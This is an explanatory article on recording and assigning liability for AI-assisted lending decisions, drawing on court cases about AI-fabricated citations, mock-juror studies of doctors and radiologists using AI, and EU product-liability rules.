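| Decision and reasons | 40,000 euros over two years, with the explanation above | Officer |
| Later events | Complaints, corrections and missed payments, each with a date | Whoever deals with them |

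The second row needs more than a product name, because suppliers regularly replace the model behind the same name. The software should lock the first view once the officer opens an output. Otherwise the officer could edit that view to match the final decision, perhaps without quite meaning to. Corrections should go in the last row so that the original entry stays visible.

The AI Act's rules on logs cover only part of the record. Under Article 26, as the European Commission reproduces it, deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial services law requires. An automatic log might show that the officer opened the dissent at 10:14, but it won't contain the officer's reason for rejecting it.

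Six months would also be too short for this two-year loan. Regulation B generally requires American lenders to keep applications for 25 months, or 12 months for business credit. The bank would do better to keep the record until the firm has repaid the loan and the time limit for legal claims has passed.

The 16 minutes per file already include time to note a first view. Completing the officer's three fields might add three minutes, which would reduce the number of files the officer could decide in a day from 30 to 25. For a small, unanimous case, two sentences and one check would be enough, and the bank could require the full explanation only for large loans, refusals and dissents.

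### Why running the prompt again isn't enough

A bank that saves only the prompt often can't recreate the outputs later, because a language model usually chooses each next word, or piece of a word, partly at random. The model assigns a probability to every option, and a setting called *temperature* controls how strongly it favours the most likely ones. At temperature *T*, the model raises each original probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1.

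Suppose a model's recommendation depends on one word, with a 70% probability of "approve" and a 30% probability of "refuse" at a temperature of 1. Three runs will all give the same answer 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "approve" rises to 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%, and at zero the model should always choose "approve".

Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical text. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked one open model the same question 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. When two words are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the text after it may then differ too.

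A repeated prompt may also fail to reproduce the original output for reasons other than chance. The supplier may have updated or withdrawn the model, a web search may find new pages, and a chat service may draw on earlier conversations. The bank therefore has to save the output the officer read.

Running the prompt again can still test how stable a recommendation was. If ten new runs give six approvals and four refusals, the officer's original "approve" could almost as easily have been a refusal. The record should label these as later runs, since they can't have influenced the decision.

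### A judge who published the outputs

Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit published an unusually complete record of this kind in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Deleon had pointed a gun at a shop cashier during a robbery, and the court had to decide whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier, which would lengthen his sentence. Earlier rulings required the judges to find that he had. Newsom agreed that the court had to follow those rulings but thought they were wrong, and he wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who supports the result.

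No reputable dictionary that Newsom knew of defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT for its ordinary meaning. The answer basically matched what he had assumed. He didn't want to rely on it just for that reason, so he asked Claude twice. Claude's second answer was slightly different, which worried him.

Newsom then put the same question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times each, in a new chat each time. The wording varied, but he found a common core: restraint required tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. He attributed the variation mainly to the models' settings, and suggested that members of the public would also word their answers differently. An appendix prints the question, the date (9 August 2024) and all 30 answers.

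Because Newsom printed the AI answers in full, a reader can check his summary of them. He wrote that every answer from ChatGPT and Claude referred to physical force, means or barriers, and the appendix confirms it. His summary doesn't mention that four of Claude's ten answers count blocking someone's path, which needs neither contact nor a device, as physical restraint. This probably wouldn't have changed his view of a robber who pointed a gun across a counter, but it could matter in a later case about a robber who stood in a doorway. A lawyer in that case could find it only in the full answers.

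He also disclosed the weak points. He noted that he had asked Claude his second question in the same chat as the first, so the earlier exchange may have influenced the answer. He couldn't establish the chat services' default settings, though one of his clerks got a similar answer from an OpenAI model with the temperature at zero. He asked only what the phrase means in general, and left it to the judges to decide whether Deleon had restrained anyone.

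The record still has gaps that a bank should avoid. Newsom described his first view only after seeing the outputs, so nobody can tell whether they affected his memory of it. The thirty similar answers also came from only three models, so they are far from independent. He used them to supplement dictionaries and other traditional tools, and they are too weak as evidence for much more than that.

### What a record costs

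A complete record holds a lot of private information. If the borrower is a sole trader, the GDPR requires the bank to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Using three models may also leave copies of the file with three suppliers. The bank can reduce the risk by removing names before it sends the file, storing each document once, and restricting who can open the record.

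The bank can't always rely on a supplier to delete its own copy. In May 2025, an American judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts but not Enterprise accounts, and the duty to save new chats ended that September. If an officer had pasted a loan file into a personal account, OpenAI could have been required to keep it without the bank's knowledge.

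The applicant may also be entitled to see the officer's notes. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. An officer's comments on a sole trader's application are probably the trader's personal data too. Officers should therefore write every note as if the applicant will read it.

Lawyers sometimes advise clients to write less down, because an opponent in court may demand the record. A saved dissent that the officer ignored would be damaging evidence if the loan went wrong. But the supplier may have a copy anyway, and without a record, an officer who checked the dissent properly has only memory to show it. Deleting records once a lawsuit seems likely can also bring penalties. The bank should set a retention period in advance and suspend deletion when a dispute begins.

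Officers may also start writing records to protect themselves. Research on accountability gives good reason to expect this from people who have already committed to a decision. An officer might list six checks that took no thought and leave out the one doubt that mattered. Longer forms would probably make this worse, because they encourage officers to fill in boxes.

The credit-risk team can check for defensive records by reading twenty at random each month, drawn from all loans, including those that are going well. If none of the twenty mentions a doubt, a change of mind or something the officer didn't check, the officers are probably leaving things out. The team should then ask them about a few of the files in person, and avoid penalising the first officer who admits to a doubt.

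## Who pays when the decision proves wrong

A loan officer whose decision goes wrong may defend it by saying that three AI models checked the application. American lawyers have tried a similar defence after filing documents that cited cases an AI had invented. Judges rejected it, but their reasons apply to only part of a loan officer's or doctor's work.

### When one AI checks another

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a lawyer went to the California Court of Appeal for a client who had lost an employment dispute. He told the judges he had drafted his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He didn't read the enhanced versions before filing them. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated.

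The lawyer said he hadn't known that AI could invent cases. The judges accepted this but still ordered him to pay the court $10,000, because lawyers must read the cases they cite. They said a lawyer who uses AI must check its citations as carefully as those of a law clerk or an intern. Nothing suggested that his client knew about the fabrications, so the judges decided her appeal on its merits, and she lost. The opposing lawyers received no money, partly because they hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

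In February 2026, the federal judge Katherine Polk Failla imposed a much heavier penalty in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*. A defense lawyer in the trademark case had filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. He said he found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, using a research tool called vLex, a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then AI again. He suggested that the checking had introduced the errors. Failla didn't believe him and concluded that AI had invented the cases from the start. She added that even if his story were true, he would have broken the rules by citing cases he hadn't read.

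Failla entered a default judgment against the client, which lost without a ruling on its arguments. Three rounds of AI review probably wouldn't have led to this by themselves. The lawyer had included another false citation in his response to her first order, cited another nonexistent case while waiting for the hearing, and then given evasive answers under oath. Failla found that he had acted in bad faith, and said she didn't object to the use of AI as such.

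In October she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had exposed the fake citations, as The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports. She had cut the fees by 10%, largely because he worked alone and had limited means.

The defence failed in both cases because the lawyers had a duty to read the sources, which they could easily have done. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* admitted that he could have used legal databases at a bar association library but said he hadn't had time. Looking up a case takes a few minutes and shows whether it exists and contains the quoted words, while another AI output can only suggest an answer. Even a perfect AI checker wouldn't have met the lawyers' duty to read the cases themselves.

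AI checks can also raise false alarms. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations to Make Accurate Representations"* (2026) describes *Dixon v. Cartagena*, a 2026 case in which a lawyer faced a complaint about 17 inaccurate quotations. He used what he called an "assisted citation-verification tool" to accuse his opponents of 40 errors. In one instance, the tool correctly reported that a quotation didn't appear in a Supreme Court case, but his opponents had attributed it to a different case and mentioned the Supreme Court only to explain what later happened to that case. The *Dixon* court then verified the opponents' quotations and citations itself.

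### Five signatures and no check

In the patent case *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), five lawyers signed filings that contained invented quotations and cited a nonexistent case. None of them had checked the citations. Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five had broken the same rule, because anyone who signs a filing has a duty to make a reasonable inquiry first and can't delegate it. She set each lawyer's penalty according to that lawyer's degree of fault.

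| Lawyer | Part in the filings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Main author | Used ChatGPT without telling the others and didn't verify its answers | $5,000, loss of permission to appear in the case, and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Lead lawyer | Never looked at the documents | $3,000, and an order to introduce checks at his firm |
| Senior colleague | Never read the documents; was on holiday abroad | $3,000 |
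| Local lawyer | Read the documents but didn't check the citations | $1,000 |
| Junior associate | Drafted other sections and made small edits; had no instruction to check the author's work | No further penalty |

The National Law Review reported the local lawyer's fine. He had also apologised and volunteered not to act as local counsel for outside lawyers for a year.

A second signature can therefore make another person liable without adding a check. The two senior lawyers each paid three times as much as the local lawyer, who had at least read the documents. If a bank's head of lending countersigns loans without reading them, Robinson's reasoning suggests that the signature should count against them rather than be treated as a formality.

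In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame. The opposite happened to the junior associate. Robinson found that the associate's superiors had put him in an "untenable position" by having him edit an experienced lawyer's work without expecting him to review its substance. A loan officer with ten minutes per file could make a similar argument, but an employer or a court might be less sympathetic.

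The lead lawyer's firm had banned AI for court filings. The ban didn't apply to the outside lawyer who wrote the faulty sections, and the firm had no procedure that would have caught his mistakes. Robinson ordered the firm to introduce one. A bank that bans AI has the same problem if it accepts a consultant's report without asking how the consultant produced it.

Breaking the rule doesn't always cost money. In October 2026, a Brooklyn judge found in *Mercante v. Tarzia* that a lawyer had broken it by citing an invented case but declined to punish him, according to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026). The rule lets judges decide whether to punish a violation, and another judge had already warned the lawyer about future mistakes.

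A client may have to pay as well. *Three Strikes and You're Out*, in The National Law Review, describes a case in which a judge made a client and its lawyer jointly responsible for a financial penalty. The judge imposed it mainly because the lawsuit had an improper purpose and the lawyer had neglected his duties, and treated signs of AI drafting as evidence of that neglect.

### Where a loan or a scan differs

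An officer can open the sales ledger to check the claim that one customer accounts for 60% of a firm's sales. An officer who skips this and relies on three models' agreement is in much the same position as the lawyers. The bank has no signature rule like the courts', but the officer would find it hard to justify skipping a check that takes a few minutes on an 80,000-euro loan.

However, an officer can't look up in a ledger whether the bank should make the loan. The officer can verify every fact and make a sensible judgement, and the firm can still fail. The question is then whether a reasonably careful officer could have made the same decision with the information available at the time.

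Medicine has a similar difficulty. A radiologist can miss an abnormality even when looking at the original scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* distinguishes understandable misses from negligent ones, and notes that the difference is hard to explain to a jury. Because of hindsight bias, jurors who have been shown the abnormality may see it easily and wonder how a trained specialist didn't. If an AI had flagged it beforehand, the radiologist could look even worse.

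### How mock jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors judge such cases. About 2,000 American adults each read one story about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either followed or rejected the recommendation. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision, with higher ratings suggesting less liability.

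Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with data from 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts in malpractice cases. The table gives the average ratings, with an obvious misprint of 60.07 corrected to 6.07.

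| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, following the AI | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Higher dose, following the AI | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Higher dose, against the AI | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, an American doctor's rating was 1.22 points higher when the AI supported the dose the doctor gave, for both the standard dose (5.77 vs. 4.55) and the higher one (5.09 vs. 3.87). In 2023, the difference was only 0.42 points. Americans may have become less inclined to excuse a doctor for following AI advice, though two surveys three years apart can differ for other reasons.

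Doctors fared worst when they rejected AI advice that matched standard care, because they went against both. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between doctors who followed the advice and those who rejected it. A loan officer who goes against both the models and the bank's lending policy should therefore expect the hardest questions, even with a good reason.

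These ratings don't predict verdicts. Participants heard no opposing experts and didn't discuss the case with other jurors. Every group also judged the same cancer story, and someone who lost a loan might provoke less sympathy than a dying patient.

In a study by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in May 2025, mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with about 73% when an AI had caught the bleed and half when the AI had missed it too, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Disagreeing with a correct AI therefore hurt the radiologist's case much more than agreeing with a mistaken one helped it.

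Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, it cut the share of jurors siding with the patient from half to a third. It also made jurors less severe when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

The bank should therefore know how often each model's warnings are false. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of good loans and 80% of bad ones, and 10 of every 100 applicants would default. The model recommends refusing 8 of those 10 and also 18 of the 90 who would repay, so 18 of its 26 recommendations to refuse, or about 69%, are false alarms. An officer who wrongly overruled one of its recommendations looks less careless to a credit-risk team that knows this figure. But the officer doesn't have that excuse for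 ignoring a specific claim that was easy to check.

### Whether a recorded first opinion helps

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, comes closest to testing a first opinion formed without AI. Mock jurors again judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with it.

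After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. After the double reading, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, nearly the same share as with no AI involved, according to AJMC (2026).

This supports having the loan officer record a view before opening the AI outputs. But the experiment measured blame, not accuracy, and the radiologist reached the same wrong answer in both versions. A bank could adopt the double reading to look careful while its officers restate their first view. Bernstein acknowledged in an AJMC interview (2026) that a second reading takes longer.

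None of these experiments gave the doctor more than one AI, so we can only infer how jurors would judge someone who used a panel. If the panel was unanimous but wrong, that would probably protect the officer somewhat, as a mistaken AI did in the cancer study, though the radiology results suggest the protection could be small. A dissent that proved right would be dangerous for the officer, because the applicant's lawyer could show that the officer had the correct answer on screen and rejected it.

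The earlier example of three models that share half their judgements gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. The majority is wrong in 15.2% of all cases, including the 4.8% of all cases in which the third model is right. So if the officer always followed the majority, the file would contain a correct dissent for about a third of the officer's mistakes.

### What the employer and the officer could face

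Someone outside the bank will usually claim against the bank, not the officer. Most legal systems make employers liable for wrongs their staff commit at work, and a bank has more money than an officer. Using software doesn't change this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

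An applicant who is mistakenly refused a loan often has no right to compensation, because banks generally have no duty to lend to a firm. The applicant may have a claim if the bank discriminated unlawfully. A sole trader could also claim under the GDPR if the bank caused harm by breaking data protection law, for instance by using someone else's debts to assess the application.

If the bank approves a loan and the firm can't repay it, the bank bears the loss. It may discipline or dismiss the officer, but it can't always recover the money from them. German courts, for example, generally don't make employees pay for slight negligence. They divide the loss when the negligence is ordinary and often make the employee pay in full when it is gross, though they may limit the amount. An officer who misjudged a contract's importance would therefore face much less risk of having to pay than one who knowingly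 skipped the ledger.

Senior managers at British banks also face personal liability for rule breaches, as described earlier, but a loan default doesn't by itself show that the bank broke any rule.

### What the providers have promised

The bank's claim against a model provider depends mainly on their contract, which the provider usually wrote. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for users outside Europe, prohibited using outputs about a person to make credit decisions about them. The terms also required users to check outputs for accuracy and limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees. An officer who used a personal account under such terms for a sole trader's application would have broken them whether or not the model's answer was wrong.

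Business contracts vary, but they often also limit a provider's liability to a year's fees. If the bank pays three providers 2,000 euros each a year, it could recover at most 6,000 euros under such limits, or 7.5% of an 80,000-euro loss. It would first have to show that a provider broke its contract, and a provider that promised only access to a model hasn't necessarily done so when the model recommends a bad loan.

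Courts can refuse to enforce some limits on a provider's liability, especially against consumers or after deliberate wrongdoing. A large bank can also negotiate before it signs. It should ask for notice of updates, help in investigating mistakes and a higher liability limit for faults the provider knew about and concealed. It can also demand that the supplier of a judge model promise to preserve every dissent in the summary, which is easier to test than a promise of good recommendations.

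Contract terms bind the bank, but they don't necessarily protect a provider from claims by applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about hiring software, a judge ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against the software's maker as an agent of the employers that used it. The ruling came at an early stage and didn't decide whether the software had discriminated. But it suggests that a provider faces more legal risk if its software screens applicants than if it only summarises their accounts.

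### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person has shown that the claim is likely to be true. The maker can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

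These rules could help a patient harmed by faulty scan-reading software. The software's maker would owe the patient the same amount even if the radiologist was also careless. The maker could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

The directive's rules would do almost nothing for a loan applicant. The directive compensates people for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial loss, and companies can't claim under it. So neither a firm refused a loan nor a bank with an unpaid loan could use it.

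General-purpose chatbots raise a further difficulty because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court decided under the old rules that a newspaper wasn't defective merely because it had printed harmful health advice. A provider could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is also just information, and a claimant would reply that the software that generated it was defective. Courts haven't settled who is right.

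The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some claims about negligent use of AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. National law therefore still governs most such claims.

### What each party in the loan case could face

| Party | After a wrongful refusal | After a bad approval |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Questions and possible discipline; personal claims are unlikely | The same, and perhaps part of the loss after serious carelessness |
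| Officer's manager | Discipline for targets or workloads that prevented a proper review | The same |
| Bank | Compensation or fines if it discriminated or broke data protection law | The unpaid loan, less anything it recovers |
| Senior manager at a British bank | Regulatory action after a rule breach and a failure to take reasonable steps | The same |
| Model providers | A possible direct claim if their output in effect decided the case | A contract claim from the bank, usually up to a limit |
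| Supplier of the judge model | A similar claim if its software in effect made the choice | A contract claim if it promised to preserve dissents and didn't |

The table omits the borrower because it simply still owes the money after a bad approval. The bank will normally pursue the borrower, and anyone who guaranteed the loan, before it considers suing a software company.

### When several providers contributed

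A claimant usually has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's mistake. A claimant can fail this "but for" test when the decision relied on several models. Suppose a bank approves any loan that at least two of three models recommend, each from a different provider, and all three wrongly recommend one. If any one model had not recommended the loan, the bank would still have approved it on the other two recommendations, so each provider can truthfully say that its own mistake made no difference.

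If only two of the models had been wrong, each mistake would have been decisive. The test therefore favours providers whose models make the same errors. In the example panel, 68% of wrong majorities are unanimous (10.4 of 15.2). With independent models, 8% would be (0.8 of 10.4).

Many legal systems make an exception when two causes would each have been enough without the other, as when two fires burn down the same house. This doesn't quite fit the panel, because one recommendation alone wouldn't have been enough. Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, proposed a broader test in 1985. Under it, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of any set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Any two of the three recommendations form such a set, so all three providers would count as causes. They would be liable only if they had also broken a duty to the claimant.

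Under both the GDPR and the Product Liability Directive, a claimant can recover the full amount from any one of several liable parties, which can then seek contributions from the others. But neither law sets each provider's share of responsibility for a panel's mistake. Equal shares would be simple, but unfair to a provider whose report included a clear warning that the judge model deleted.

The providers will argue that the officer caused the loss if the officer was free to reject the outputs and had the accounts to check them against. That argument is weaker if the software paid out automatically or hid a dissenting output. A bank may therefore end up telling the providers that their models made a decision it has attributed to its officer when answering the regulator.

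The decision record could settle part of this dispute. If the officer wrote that Model B's statement about the contract renewal had changed their mind, the bank can identify the output it relied on and ask Model B's provider where the statement came from. If the officer wrote only that two of three models recommended approval, the bank can't show which provider's mistake mattered.
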